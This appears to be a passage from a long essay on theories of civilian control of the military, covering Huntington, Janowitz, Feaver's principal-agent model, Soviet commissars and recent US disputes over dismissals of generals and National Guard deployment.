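Cohen's cases show that politicians can interfere in military decisions and still win, but not that interference causes victory, because he chose leaders who won. Hitler also interfered in tactics, and Huntington uses him as an example of why politicians shouldn't. Cohen's leaders probably did better because they questioned their generals closely and replaced poor ones, whereas Hitler punished officers who told him bad news. But it is harder for politicians to follow a rule about interfering well than one that tells them to keep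 out.

Officers have also drawn their own conclusions from Huntington. Brooks quotes Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the US Army War College, who wrote in 2015 that soldiers had been raised on Huntington's logic since they were junior lieutenants. Owens complains that many officers think military autonomy lets them campaign for particular policies and insist that civilians follow their advice. Finer had warned about this claim to sole competence.

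Brooks gives an example from President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal and other commanders pressed for a large counterinsurgency campaign with more troops, and seemed dismayed when told that their public appeals were limiting the President's options. Ten years later McChrystal said that the war was the civilians' responsibility, but that as a "technician" he had needed the troops to reach his objectives. Brooks thinks this shows how narrowly he saw his role. Huntington told officers to keep political considerations out of their professional analysis, and an officer who does so can't easily judge whether a plan is worth its political consequences. Generals who had never read Huntington might also have asked for more troops.

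*It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) partly blames the separation of operations from politics for America's failures in long counterinsurgencies. This claim goes further than the evidence allows, since armies with quite different ideas about politics have also lost such wars.

Huntington's defenders mostly give up his forecast but keep his concepts. Owens thinks Huntington's best ideas, such as the difference between civilian and military roles and the importance of professionalism, do not depend on the parts that failed. Feaver, who offers a rival theory based on monitoring and punishment, credits the book's survival partly to its deductive logic, which most of its critics could not match. Nielson (2012), in *American Civil-military Relations Today*, finds the two imperatives and the two types of control useful. But she considers objective control weakest on how political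 leaders should deal with their most senior officers, where the line between policy and operations is hardest to draw.

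## Control by ties to society: Janowitz

Huntington wanted officers to live and think apart from civilian society. Morris Janowitz thought that by 1960 American officers could no longer do this, because their work had become too similar to civilian work and too closely tied to politics. *The Professional Soldier* describes who these officers were and argues that a country controls them best by keeping them close to its values and teaching them the political effects of force.

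### The officers Janowitz studied

Janowitz surveyed more than 1,500 members of the American military, from generals and admirals to staff officers in the Pentagon. He described senior officers as coming mainly from long-established Protestant families of some social standing, often in the countryside.

Janowitz sorted officers into three types, which *The Military Profession, Professional Mastery and Military Thinking* explains for Australian officers. The *heroic leader* is a warrior who values honour and tradition and expects to be obeyed. The *military manager* consults his subordinates when there is time and weighs the present mission against longer-term goals. The *military technologist* is a specialist, for instance in engineering, who may need a broader outlook before he can hold high command. These types are simplified, and a real officer may combine them. Janowitz thought an army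 needed all three, but he saw the manager gaining ground on the heroic leader. The senior officers who adapted best had often followed unusual careers, with postings abroad, at universities or outside their own specialism.

The rise of the manager was part of what sociologists call *convergence*, the growing similarity of military and civilian work. Modern forces need mechanics, accountants and personnel managers, who do much the same job in or out of uniform. Specialists also know things their commanders don't, so commanders have to persuade as well as give orders. But convergence has a limit because members of the armed forces remain, as an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine puts it, "specialists in making use of violence and mass destruction".

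Janowitz's evidence soon became dated. Cox (1978) pointed out in *Military Leadership in the 1990s* that Janowitz had gathered it in the 1950s, when the Air Force was less than ten years old and its leaders had come from the Army. Cox's comparison sample of senior commanders had 106 Air Force generals and 204 admirals, but no Marines.

Cox, an Air Force officer at the Naval War College, then surveyed 892 officers with the potential to become generals or admirals. Most came from lower-middle-class families in towns and cities. Like earlier leaders, they called themselves conservative. Their conservatism was associated with combat experience, and social background did little to explain it. Cox suspected that what happens to officers during their service matters more than where they come from. If so, recruiting from different families would do little to change an officer corps' politics.

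These officers also felt isolated from a society that they thought did not appreciate them, yet they did not question civilian control. This counts against the idea that obedience depends on close ties to society, but the evidence is not strong, because officers hoping for promotion had good reason to give the approved answer.

### The constabulary force

Janowitz proposed that the armed forces become a *constabulary force*, which is always ready to act, uses as little violence as it can, and aims at workable relations between states instead of victory. He took from police work the idea of a permanent service that keeps violence down and never expects to defeat its enemy for good, but despite the name, he did not want soldiers to become police.

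Nuclear weapons led Janowitz to this idea. An army can mobilise for war, win and go home only if it can defeat its enemy without unbearable losses. Once the superpowers could destroy each other, neither could win a total war in any useful sense. Their forces had to deter attack every day, so the old division between peacetime and wartime meant little. They also had to fight limited wars without letting them escalate, so a commander's choice of target could matter as much politically as a diplomat's choice of words.

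American officers disagreed about whether to accept this. Those Janowitz called *absolutists* thought wars should end in total victory. *Pragmatists* thought force was one tool among several, along with economic and ideological ones, and that too much could be as self-defeating as too little. In the Korean War, General MacArthur wanted total victory, while his successor, General Ridgway, accepted limited aims because they served America's alliances. Janowitz sided with the pragmatists.

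The dispute affects civilian control as well as strategy. An absolutist is likely to see a president's limits on a war as interference by people who don't understand war, while a pragmatist expects such limits and may even suggest them.

### How the ties are meant to work

Janowitz expected the constabulary officer to obey for several reasons that reinforce one another. Law and tradition put civilians in charge, and civilian authorities supervise the military. The officer's professional standards require him to obey. He shares the values of the society he serves, so he has less reason to think that civilians are betraying it. And because he has studied the political effects of force, he can see why a government might reject the militarily strongest option.

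Civilians have to do their part too. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Chore or Challenge* (1964) quotes Janowitz's complaint that civilian society "prefers to remain uninformed" about the military. Officers are unlikely to feel understood by a public that isn't interested in them.

Larson (1974), in *Military professionalism and civil control*, compared Huntington's prescription with Janowitz's. They differ on most points.

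| | Huntington | Janowitz |
|---|---|---|
| What officers should know | How to manage violence | How to manage violence, and what it does to politics |
| Purpose of force | Efficient victory | Workable international relations, with measured force |
| Relation to society | Apart from it, with a distinct outlook | Part of it, with shared values |
| Politics | Stay out of policy as well as party politics | Stay out of party politics but understand policy |
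| Civilians' job | Set the goals and respect military autonomy | Set the goals and keep supervising |
| Why officers obey | Professional neutrality | Law, professional standards and shared values |

But Larson also noticed that both authors looked for controls inside the profession, whereas the American government after the Second World War tried to strengthen control through administrative and political arrangements outside the military.

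Feaver's main objection in 1996 was that Janowitz, for all his criticism of Huntington, gave much the same answer, because both relied on officers' professionalism. Suppose a general decides that the president's limits on a war are a disaster. The law requires him to obey, but he follows the law because of his own professional standards. If those standards fail, Janowitz offers little more than Huntington does to keep him obedient.

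Janowitz could reply that he names things a government can change, such as staff college courses and the supervision of the forces, whereas Huntington mostly advises civilians to leave officers alone. That makes Janowitz's version more useful, but it doesn't answer Feaver, because nothing guarantees that the courses will work. In *Right or Wrong* (2025), Feaver judged that his article had been right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice. He now thinks thirty years of American experience show how much depends on norms, above all the norm that civilians have the right to be wrong.

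Relying on shared values for control has another weakness, which Feaver's objection does not cover. When a society is bitterly split, officers who hold its values will also be drawn into its quarrels. Chile's naval officers, for example, seem to have shared the middle class's discontent before the 1973 coup.

### Can officers avoid politics without understanding it?

Janowitz wrote that professionalism did not mean being so far "above politics" as to be unpolitical. Brooks builds on this in her 2020 article, arguing that Huntington's norms of professional conduct contain three paradoxes.

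The norms forbid political activity but also make it easier, because an officer who believes that professionals are apolitical by definition has no reason to ask whether his own conduct is political. He may resign in protest over a president's plan, seeing this as a matter of conscience, and not notice that he has made the plan politically harder to pursue. Gregory Foster questioned his students at the National Defense University over six years and found that more than a third did not think mass resignations against administration policy would amount to a crisis in civil-military relations.

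The norms also weaken civilian control, even as they protect civilian authority. Officers obey orders but resent questions about how they carry them out, and presidents who accept the same norms stop asking. Brooks's example is Donald Trump, who in his first term gave commanders much more freedom to decide on raids and air strikes. From October 2017 the American command in Afghanistan kept Afghan forces' casualties and performance measures secret, and in 2019 it stopped assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled. Nobody had disobeyed an order, but the public had lost much of the information it needed to judge the war. Brooks concedes that Trump may also have wanted to please the troops, so Huntington's influence is only one possible explanation.

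The last paradox is that norms meant to produce effective armies can make them strategically ineffective. In the 2009 review of the Afghan war, General McChrystal's report used "defeat" fourteen times about the Taliban. When officials asked what he meant, he said he meant "degrade". They asked whether this smaller aim required fewer troops, and he said he still needed 40,000.

These are good examples of officers who needed to know more about politics. But in Stepan's account, studying politics helped persuade Brazil's officers that they could govern. Janowitz's advice is therefore safe only if it specifies what officers learn. *The Continuing Relevance of Morris Janowitz’s The Professional Soldier* recommends teaching them how military operations affect international politics, which is a very different subject from land reform at home. The two subjects are harder to separate in a counterinsurgency,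 where officers study the same domestic questions in another country.

Huntington's simple rule, "stay out of politics", is easier to teach and enforce than "understand politics but don't take sides". Brooks answers that many officers don't follow Huntington's rule anyway, and she collects surveys to show it.

Since the 1970s American officers have increasingly identified with a party, mostly the Republicans. Heidi Urben surveyed more than 4,000 serving Army officers in 2009. A quarter thought it appropriate for serving personnel to criticise elected officials in public, and a third wanted no limits on their public political expression. In a survey of West Point cadets and National Defense University officers in 2015 and 2016, a third said they had seen military friends make rude comments about the president on social media. The share who make such comments may be smaller, since several respondents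 may have seen the same friend's posts.

Other surveys asked veterans who had served at high levels whether an officer should leave in protest if a civilian superior ordered something unwise. In the late 1990s, 28 per cent thought this appropriate, compared with 63 per cent in 2013. Because the question was about unwise orders, not illegal ones, the answers suggest that many of these veterans did not accept that civilians have a right to be wrong. But different organisations ran the two surveys, and two long wars came between them.

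All these surveys are at least ten years old. They also can't show whether the norm fails because it is vague, as Brooks argues, or because officers never properly learned it, as a defender of Huntington could say. Testing this would require comparing officers who had received different teaching, which none of the surveys did.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Partisan officers are one problem, but politicians can also draw the military into politics. Since Trump returned to office in 2025, Democrats and Republicans have accused each other of doing this.

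The largest dispute is over dismissals. In February 2025 Trump fired General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 16 months into a four-year term. On the same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy, and General James Slife, the Air Force's second-ranking officer, according to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*. In April 2026 he forced General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, to retire. In October he fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Chiefs' top planner. El Cronista's *The ‘Pentagon purge’ explained* puts the total at about two dozen senior officers.

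Hegseth says he is restoring accountability. He told Fox News that a president should be able to choose his own adviser. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Масови съкращения в Пентагона, Хегсет уволни генерали и обеща безкомпромисна армия* reports that he told troops on 30 September 2026 that generals who clung to the "woke" department, or who seemed to treat civilian control as only a recommendation, no longer worked there. On this account, earlier diversity programmes politicised the forces, and he is reversing that. The Pentagon says it fired Sylvia for severe misconduct, and an official said investigators suspect him of leaking classified information.

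Critics say that Hegseth is choosing officers for their politics. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, accused him of "purging a generation of great leaders", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026). The Republican senator Mike Rounds said that cutting senior posts might be valid but that he wanted to see the reasoning first. Știrile ProTV's *„Curățenie” masivă la Pentagon*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the New York Times, says that Hegseth removed seven Army officers from a list that a board of senior officers had selected for promotion. Unnamed military officials told the New York Times that he wants leaders who share his political views.

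Hegseth also claimed a 20 per cent reduction in generals and admirals, but the number on active duty rose from 831 at the end of May 2025 to 851 at the end of July 2026, according to Vanguard's *US cut number of generals, admirals by 20%* (2026). He has ordered the services to complete the cut by 1 January 2027.

Neither Huntington nor Janowitz would deny a president's right to dismiss generals, and civilian control looks firm by Desch's test of who gets their way. The dispute is about the reasons for the dismissals. If promotion depends on sharing the administration's outlook, that is what Huntington called subjective control. Janowitz's theory helps less here because he wanted officers to share their society's values, and Americans disagree about what those are. Hegseth can cite the president's election as evidence of those values, while his critics can cite the military's recruitment from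 the whole population.

The effect on officers will take longer to see. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll, who resigned in 2026, reportedly warned Trump that the blocked promotions were making soldiers doubt that the system was fair. Nobody expects American officers to rebel over lost promotions, as some Spanish officers may have done in 1936, but they can leak information, resign or stop giving unwelcome advice.

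In June 2025, after protests against immigration enforcement in Los Angeles turned violent, Trump took 4,000 members of California's National Guard into federal service. He said they were needed to protect federal personnel and property. Governor Gavin Newsom sued, and a district judge ordered Trump to return the Guard to the state, but an appeals court temporarily blocked the order.

On 23 October 2026 that court ruled 2–1 against Trump, relying on a Supreme Court ruling in a similar case from Illinois. The majority, one judge appointed by Trump and one by President Biden, found that sporadic violence was not a rebellion. They also found that the administration had not met the legal conditions for calling up the Guard on the ground that regular forces could not enforce the law. This account comes from *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) on RedState, a conservative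 site with no obvious reason to exaggerate the defeat.

Both men who claimed these soldiers were elected civilians, so even a Guard officer who sincerely believed in civilian control could not tell from that belief alone whom to obey. The question was settled by law, as Janowitz would have wanted, but the appeals court took sixteen months to rule. Meanwhile, some officers reportedly lost their posts after disagreeing with Hegseth over issues including the use of troops on American streets. The Pentagon has not confirmed this.

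In late 2025 Kelly and several other Democrats in Congress released a video reminding service members that they could refuse unlawful orders. Hegseth argued that it undermined military discipline. He threatened Kelly, a retired Navy captain, with a court-martial, then censured him and began proceedings that could have reduced his retired rank and pay. Kelly sued in January 2026, saying that the Pentagon was punishing him for constitutionally protected political speech, according to Raw Story's *Pete Hegseth sued by Mark Kelly after demotion threat* (2026).

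In February Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment while the case continues, and the government appealed. According to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026), the appeal was still pending in mid-September.

Each side could accuse the other of politicising the forces. The video restated ordinary military law, but politicians from one party addressed it directly to troops serving under a president from the other, which invited soldiers to suspect his orders in particular. Hegseth responded by using military discipline against a senator from the opposing party. Leon's decision depended heavily on Kelly being retired, so it does little to protect a serving officer who says the same thing.

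## Control by monitoring and punishment: Feaver

Huntington and Janowitz both expected officers to obey because of what they believe. Peter Feaver wanted a theory that also covers officers who dislike an order and wonder whether they could get away with ignoring it. *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilian leaders as a *principal*, someone who delegates a task, and the armed forces as the *agent* who carries it out. Economists describe employers and employees in the same way. The agent may not want what the principal wants, and usually knows more about the work.

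In Feaver's terms, soldiers *work* when they do their best to carry out civilians' wishes and *shirk* when they follow their own. A general who energetically fights a bigger war than the president wants is therefore shirking, and so is an officer who stalls or leaks to the press to damage a policy. *Agency Theory*, an article that asks whether Feaver's model suits Africa, explains that he also counts it as shirking when officers obey civilians' orders but undermine their authority, for example by deciding for themselves which questions civilians may settle.

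Bad advice is the form of shirking that civilians find hardest to recognise. The article compares a minister to a car owner who must ask a mechanic which repairs the car needs. The mechanic earns more from expensive repairs, and the owner can't check the advice. Likewise, generals who want to avoid a mission can exaggerate the number of troops it would need.

Feaver assumes that soldiers want honour, as much autonomy as possible, and policies that give them overwhelming superiority in battle and don't risk their lives needlessly. The desire for honour usually favours obedience, so he still treats the beliefs that Huntington and Janowitz relied on as one influence on what soldiers want.

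### The order of moves

Feaver describes control as a game in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do next.

1. Civilians decide how closely to watch the soldiers. Distant monitoring is cheap. Intrusive monitoring takes more of the civilians' time and annoys the soldiers.
2. The soldiers decide whether to work or shirk.
3. If they shirk, civilians may or may not find out.
4. If civilians find out, they decide whether to punish.

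At the second step, soldiers have to guess what will happen at the third and fourth. Civilians have to guess what the soldiers will choose before deciding how much to monitor them.

The least intrusive ways to monitor the military include choosing officers carefully and relying on what Feaver calls *fire alarms*, outsiders such as journalists and rival services who have their own reasons to report misconduct. *Police patrols*, such as audits and congressional hearings, are more intrusive. Civilians can also write the rules of engagement themselves or take a task away from the military. Their punishments include cutting budgets and, for an individual officer, forcing him to retire at a lower rank, putting him on trial or refusing to meet with him.

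Feaver also counts intrusive monitoring as a punishment, because soldiers value their autonomy. Civilians can therefore reward good behaviour by watching less closely. This makes Huntington's objective control a special case of Feaver's theory, in which the reward is autonomy. It also suggests a drawback of constant close monitoring, since civilians can no longer threaten it as a punishment.

### When does obedience pay?

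The following condition is a simplification of the soldiers' choice, not Feaver's own formula. Soldiers work when

*g* < *q* × *r* × *k*

Here *g* is what soldiers gain by shirking, *q* is the chance that civilians detect it, *r* is the chance that civilians punish what they detect, and *k* is how much the punishment harms the soldiers.

If *g* is 10, *r* is 0.5 and *k* is 50, the expected punishment is 25 × *q*, so soldiers work only if the chance of detection is above 0.4. If the president is politically weak and *r* falls to 0.2, the expected punishment is 10 × *q*. That can't exceed 10 even if civilians detect everything, so no amount of monitoring is enough to make soldiers work.

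The next table adds two invented levels of monitoring, with *k* still at 50. Distant monitoring detects 30 per cent of shirking and intrusive monitoring detects 60 per cent.

| Gain from shirking | Chance of punishment if detected | Under distant monitoring | Under intrusive monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Work (5 < 7.5) | Work (5 < 15) |
| 10 | 0.5 | Shirk (10 > 7.5) | Work (10 < 15) |
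| 10 | 0.2 | Shirk (10 > 3) | Shirk (10 > 6) |

In the top row, civilians don't need to watch closely, which is roughly the situation Huntington hoped for. In the middle row, soldiers shirk unless civilians monitor them closely. In the bottom row, soldiers shirk either way. Civilians might still watch closely because they can correct some of the shirking they see, or because they overestimate how much soldiers fear them.

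Civilians can also reduce *g* by appointing commanders who mostly agree with them. If *g* falls from 10 to 4, soldiers will work whenever the chance of detection is above 0.4, even with *r* at 0.2.

### From the Cold War to the 1990s

Feaver places the Cold War roughly in the middle row. Owens (2003) reports in *Civilian Rumsfeld* that Feaver found a wide gap between what American civilians and officers wanted, but officers still worked. Intrusive monitoring was fairly easy, and officers thought civilians would probably punish them for shirking. Feaver attributes much of this belief to President Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur.

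MacArthur commanded the American-led forces in Korea when China entered the war in late 1950. Truman wanted to keep the war limited, while MacArthur wanted to carry it to China and said so in public. In December Washington ordered commanders to clear their statements on foreign policy. The following March, knowing that Truman was about to propose talks, MacArthur issued a statement threatening China with a wider war. On 5 April 1951 the Republican leader in the House of Representatives read out a letter in which MacArthur supported using Chinese Nationalist troops against the mainland. Truman dismissed him six days later.

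MacArthur shirked openly, so the chance of detection was close to 1. He had reason to think Truman would not dare to punish him, because MacArthur was a war hero and less than a third of Americans approved of the President. With *g* at 10 and *k* at 50, any chance of punishment below 0.2 would have made shirking worthwhile. He was also 71 and near the end of his career, so he had less to lose from dismissal than a younger general. The punishment came too late to deter MacArthur, but it showed other officers that even an unpopular president might dismiss a popular general.

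Feaver describes the 1990s as a decade of intrusive monitoring and shirking. The gap between civilians' and officers' preferences had widened. The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 had strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. General Colin Powell, who was popular and politically skilled, held that post when Bill Clinton became president. Clinton had avoided the Vietnam draft and had an awkward relationship with the military, so officers did not expect him to punish them.

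In the autumn of 1992 Powell argued publicly against a limited American intervention in Bosnia, first in an interview with the New York Times and then in an article under his own name. President George H. W. Bush was also reluctant to intervene, so Powell was not defying him. A bigger fight followed Clinton's election that November. Clinton had promised to let gay people serve openly, and the Joint Chiefs told him they strongly opposed it. Officers lobbied Congress, and the press received leaks about mass resignations. Clinton settled for "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", which let gay people serve only if they kept their sexuality secret. Powell completed his term in September 1993, and Clinton awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom.

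Clinton hardly needed better monitoring, since he knew exactly what the chiefs thought. If *r* is close to zero, knowing more does not help.

But it is not clear that Powell shirked. The policy was still under discussion, so he had no order to disobey. Congress also has authority over the armed forces, and many of its members agreed with the chiefs, including Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. An agent can't satisfy two principals who disagree. Feaver's rule is that officers may advise strenuously against a bad policy but must carry it out faithfully, because even "foolish working" is better than "enlightened shirking". By that rule, the chiefs' advice to Clinton was legitimate, but the leaks about resignations were not, because they made the President's decision politically harder instead of informing it.

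Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, used these two cases, which they regard as clear insubordination, to work out when civilians punish shirking. They found that the decision depended on how much the issue mattered to the civilian leader and whether the rest of the military supported punishment. Truman was trying to avoid a war with China, and the Joint Chiefs had agreed that MacArthur should go. Clinton would have had to punish the chairman of the Joint Chiefs for a view that the other chiefs shared.

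Two cases can't show which factor matters more, but support within the military seems to explain them better than the president's popularity. Truman was deeply unpopular when he dismissed MacArthur, whereas Clinton had just won an election and more than half of Americans approved of him. Feaver expected each side's political strength to affect whether civilians punish, so anyone applying his theory should consider which generals would support a dismissal as well as the polls.

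### Is this the best explanation of the 1990s?

Desch attributes the same friction to the disappearance of the Soviet threat. The timing fits both theories, since the Cold War ended shortly before Powell and Clinton clashed. Nielsen adds that scholars never agreed on how serious the problem was.

The years after 2001 provide a little evidence for choosing between the two explanations. The country had a foreign enemy again, and President George W. Bush admired the armed forces, but relations with senior officers were bad. Sheppard and Groves (2015), in *Post-9/11 Civil-Military Relations*, blame Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who berated officers and silenced those who wanted more troops for the invasion of Iraq. Anonymous officers attacked him in the press. This fits Feaver's pattern of close monitoring and shirking better than it fits Desch's theory, although Desch could reply that terrorists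 were a weaker threat than the Soviet Union and did not unite the country in the same way.

More seriously, anyone applying Feaver's theory can usually find a plausible explanation for whatever happened. Owens reports that Feaver found intrusive monitoring in the 1990s, but then writes that there was practically no civilian oversight under Clinton. If civilians weren't watching, they should have watched more, but more monitoring would have been useless if they were already watching and nobody feared them. Swain's *About Face* applies the same principal-agent theory and concludes that the American military is more likely to shirk under Republican presidents, the reverse of what the clash with Clinton suggests. Observers can avoid fitting the explanation to the outcome by estimating the gap between civilian and military preferences, the closeness of monitoring and the chance of punishment before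 looking at how soldiers behaved.

Rumsfeld's case also shows that punishment can do harm. Owens, who thought Rumsfeld was right to assert civilian control, warned that officers believed he wanted only "yes-men". Suppose officers who work honestly still face a chance *e* of punishment because civilians dislike their advice. Soldiers then work only when *g* < (*q* × *r* − *e*) × *k*. With *g* at 10, *q* at 0.6, *r* at 0.5 and *k* at 50, honest officers obey if *e* is below 0.1. Once they expect a one-in-ten chance of punishment for speaking frankly, the threat of punishment no longer gives them enough reason to obey. The dismissals in the United States since 2025 will therefore deter shirking only if officers believe the dismissals were based on conduct, not political views.

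### Fear or conviction?

Soldiers also obey because they think they should. George Marshall, the American army's chief of staff in the Second World War, refused even to vote because he thought it might make it harder to serve a president of either party. Nobody could have detected or punished a vote in a secret ballot, so fear of punishment does not explain his restraint.

Feaver can fit Marshall into the theory by saying that Marshall's sense of honour made *g* very small. This is reasonable, but it brings back the circularity that Finer found in Huntington unless there is separate evidence of what officers believe, such as how they behave when they are unlikely to be caught.

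Officers' belief in civilian control probably also affects the chance of punishment. The Joint Chiefs supported Truman partly because they believed that a president may overrule a general. If they had sided with MacArthur, Truman would have found it much harder to dismiss him. Feaver accepts something like this when he writes that the power to punish depends on the military's willingness to accept punishment. But officers' belief in civilian control may be weaker than their speeches suggest. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, Feaver and Kohn (2021) write that most senior officers support civilian control but have thought little about how it works, and that civilian officials seem to think about it even less.

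### Principled agents and later tests

Jeffrey Donnithorne accepts much of Feaver's theory but thinks it misjudges why the services resist civilians. Donnithorne (2010) argued that each service's culture shapes what it wants. In his 2018 book *Four Guardians*, he calls the services *principled agents*, which interpret unclear policies through their own traditions.

Donnithorne makes three main criticisms of Feaver, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, by the Army strategist Jim Golby. Feaver does not separate advising on a policy from carrying it out. He asks whether the military complies but not how. He also treats the military as one agent, although the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines want different things.

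Separating advice from execution helps explain the case of Powell, who was resisting a policy that Clinton had not yet settled. Donnithorne's most useful idea is *implementation slack*, the freedom soldiers will have in carrying out a policy. While officers are still advising, they bargain over this freedom as well as the policy. A service might accept a mission it dislikes in return for less supervision. Civilians could then see willing compliance and overlook the supervision they gave up to get it.

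Donnithorne also asks whether a policy is clear, consistent and feasible. If civilians give an impossible order, failing to carry it out is not shirking. This is a fair correction, because a minister may be unable to tell whether the military failed because the task was impossible or because it did not try hard enough.

Golby is less convinced by Donnithorne's claim that American officers never ask whether to comply. In his experience, senior officers sometimes do want to avoid missions, and a service may have bad principles. Donnithorne's two historical cases are the creation of a rapid deployment force for the Middle East and the Goldwater–Nichols Act, which reduced the services' power. He examines no case after 1986, so the book can't show whether service cultures still have the same effect.

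Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that as new technology lets presidents watch operations more closely, officers who expect to lose autonomy will bargain more over the resources a president commits. General McChrystal's insistence on more troops for Afghanistan fits this argument, although he may simply have thought he needed them. Closer monitoring may therefore change what soldiers and civilians argue about without making soldiers more obedient.

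Monitoring can even encourage shirking. *More monitoring can induce less effort* (Cowen and Glazer, 1996) shows that this can happen in a general model of employment when pay falls sharply once observed shirking passes a fixed limit. A worker who doesn't know how much his employer can see will stay well inside the limit to be safe, but if he knows that the employer measures accurately, he can shirk right up to it. Armies often have such limits, such as inspections that units either pass or fail, but the model does not show how often soldiers behave this way.

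Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, also thinks direct oversight of the American services has a mixed record, and looks for an alternative in the economist Gordon Tullock's work on bureaucracy. Competition between services can work as one of Feaver's fire alarms, but it can be hard to distinguish from shirking. In 1949, after the defence secretary cancelled a new aircraft carrier, admirals publicly attacked the Air Force's B-36 bomber. Congress learned much about the bomber's weaknesses, but the Navy's chief lost his job.

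In *How do We Watch the Watchers?*, Pimenta (2023) adds the civilian staff of defence ministries as a second agent. Ministers rely on these officials to monitor the soldiers, but the officials have their own interests and may also shirk.

### Where civilians cannot punish

Feaver confines his theory to countries where soldiers accept that civilians may punish them. Elsewhere, an attempt to punish an officer may provoke the coup it was meant to prevent, as President Obote's move against Idi Amin did. A president who knows this will hesitate to punish, and his officers know he will, so punishment is least likely in the countries that most need it.

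*Agency Theory* argues that Feaver is too cautious, because a coup is the most extreme form of shirking and regional organisations can punish it when a government can't. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community sent troops into Lesotho in response to a suspected coup. The African Union suspended Mauritania after its 2005 coup, but this did not reverse it. The record of African coups since 2020 is no more encouraging. Outside punishment also comes mostly after a coup, so it does little about officers who delay carrying out orders or threaten ministers in private.

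The United States has had the same problem with foreign armies it trains. Biddle (2017) argues that these armies' interests often differ greatly from America's, and that the United States struggles to monitor them and has few ways to enforce an agreement. As a result, it usually gets little influence for its money. He thinks the aid needs close supervision and firm conditions, which it rarely has. American officials are often reluctant to carry out a threat to withdraw because they need the foreign army to keep fighting, and its commanders know this.

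## Control by party officers and rival forces

Feaver's theory assumes that soldiers will accept punishment. Rulers who can't count on this have tried to make plotting difficult instead. Some place people they trust inside the army to watch its commanders, and some build up other armed forces that could fight it.

Communist parties went furthest in watching armies from inside. In *Politics and the Russian Army*, Brian Taylor calls this the *penetration model*, a term he takes from the political scientist Eric Nordlinger. Nordlinger warned that the model works only in tightly controlled dictatorships, and that it can provoke an army to intervene to defend its autonomy. The model is a form of what Huntington called subjective control, because the party also tries to make officers share its outlook.

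### From commissar to deputy

In 1918 the Bolsheviks needed trained officers, and most of those they could find had served the Tsar. Leon Trotsky, who ran the Red Army, therefore attached a party representative, or commissar, to each commander. His April order, *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (1918), let the commissar see every report and required him to countersign orders. By signing, he vouched that the commander had no counterrevolutionary motive. Only the commander was responsible for whether the plan worked. A commissar who merely thought a plan was bad had to let it go ahead and complain to a higher council.

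The commissar was supposed to check officers' motives and leave tactics to them. This was difficult because a retreat could be either good tactics or treason, and only someone who understood tactics could tell which. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, commissars usually lacked military competence, and professional officers resented their interference.

Over the next 24 years the party changed its mind five times.

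| Period | Who commanded |
|---|---|
| 1918 to mid-1920s | Commander and commissar, with two signatures on each order |
| Mid-1920s to 1937 | Increasingly the commander alone |
| August 1937 to August 1940 | Commander and commissar |
| August 1940 to July 1941 | Commander alone, with a political deputy |
| July 1941 to October 1942 | Commander and commissar |
| From October 1942 | Commander alone, with a political deputy |

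Trotsky's successor, Mikhail Frunze, began the change to single command in 1925 (Connolly, 1981, *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command*). He introduced it one unit at a time, depending on how far the party trusted the commander. By then more than three-quarters of corps commanders and almost half of lower-level commanders were party members. By 1931 every unit had a single commander.

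The commissars returned in 1937, when Stalin was purging the officer corps. They helped choose which officers to purge and were then purged themselves. The historian Roger Reese found that the army replaced the officers it lost, so it kept its size but became less competent (summarised in Petersen's MIT *Lecture 5*, 2003).

The government abolished the commissars in 1940, saying they had done their job, and restored them three weeks after the German invasion of June 1941. The new order, *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), made commissars and commanders equally responsible for their unit's military tasks. This was more responsibility than Trotsky had given the commissars.

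Fifteen months later, during the battle of Stalingrad, the government abolished the commissars for good. In *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), it conceded that the system had grown out of "a certain distrust for the commanding cadres" and could now hinder command of the troops. It said it trusted the commanders because of their conduct in battle. The commissar became the commander's deputy for political affairs, or *zampolit*.

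These dates suggest that the party put commissars beside its commanders when it most doubted their loyalty, and gave up joint command once it trusted them. War alone does not explain the pattern, since the party restored the commissars in 1941 and abolished them in 1942 during the same war.

### Several watchers in each unit

Soviet officers remained under party supervision even under single command. The CIA's *Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces* (1980) describes the system late in the Cold War. The zampolits belonged to the Main Political Administration, which was part of the Defence Ministry but had the standing of a department of the party's Central Committee. Its officers, who served at every level down to the company, taught party doctrine, reported on morale, checked that units carried out party policy and helped to choose and assess commanders.

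Party cells were another check on officers, because members of all ranks met in them and a private could criticise his colonel. *A General and the Apparatchiks* (Kolkowicz, 1966) describes how the party tried Major General Rogatiuk for "uncommunist" behaviour in a ritual designed to humiliate him. The party published the story as a warning to other officers.

The secret police, which became the KGB in 1954, had its own "special departments" in the forces. Their official task was to catch spies, but they also reported on officers' political reliability through a separate channel. A different department of the Central Committee supervised the *nomenklatura*, the list of posts that nobody could fill without party approval.

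Using several channels to watch the army helps because a plotter has to escape all of them. Suppose each of three watchers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a plot. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If they collude so closely that they all notice a plot or all miss it, the chance is still only 30 per cent.

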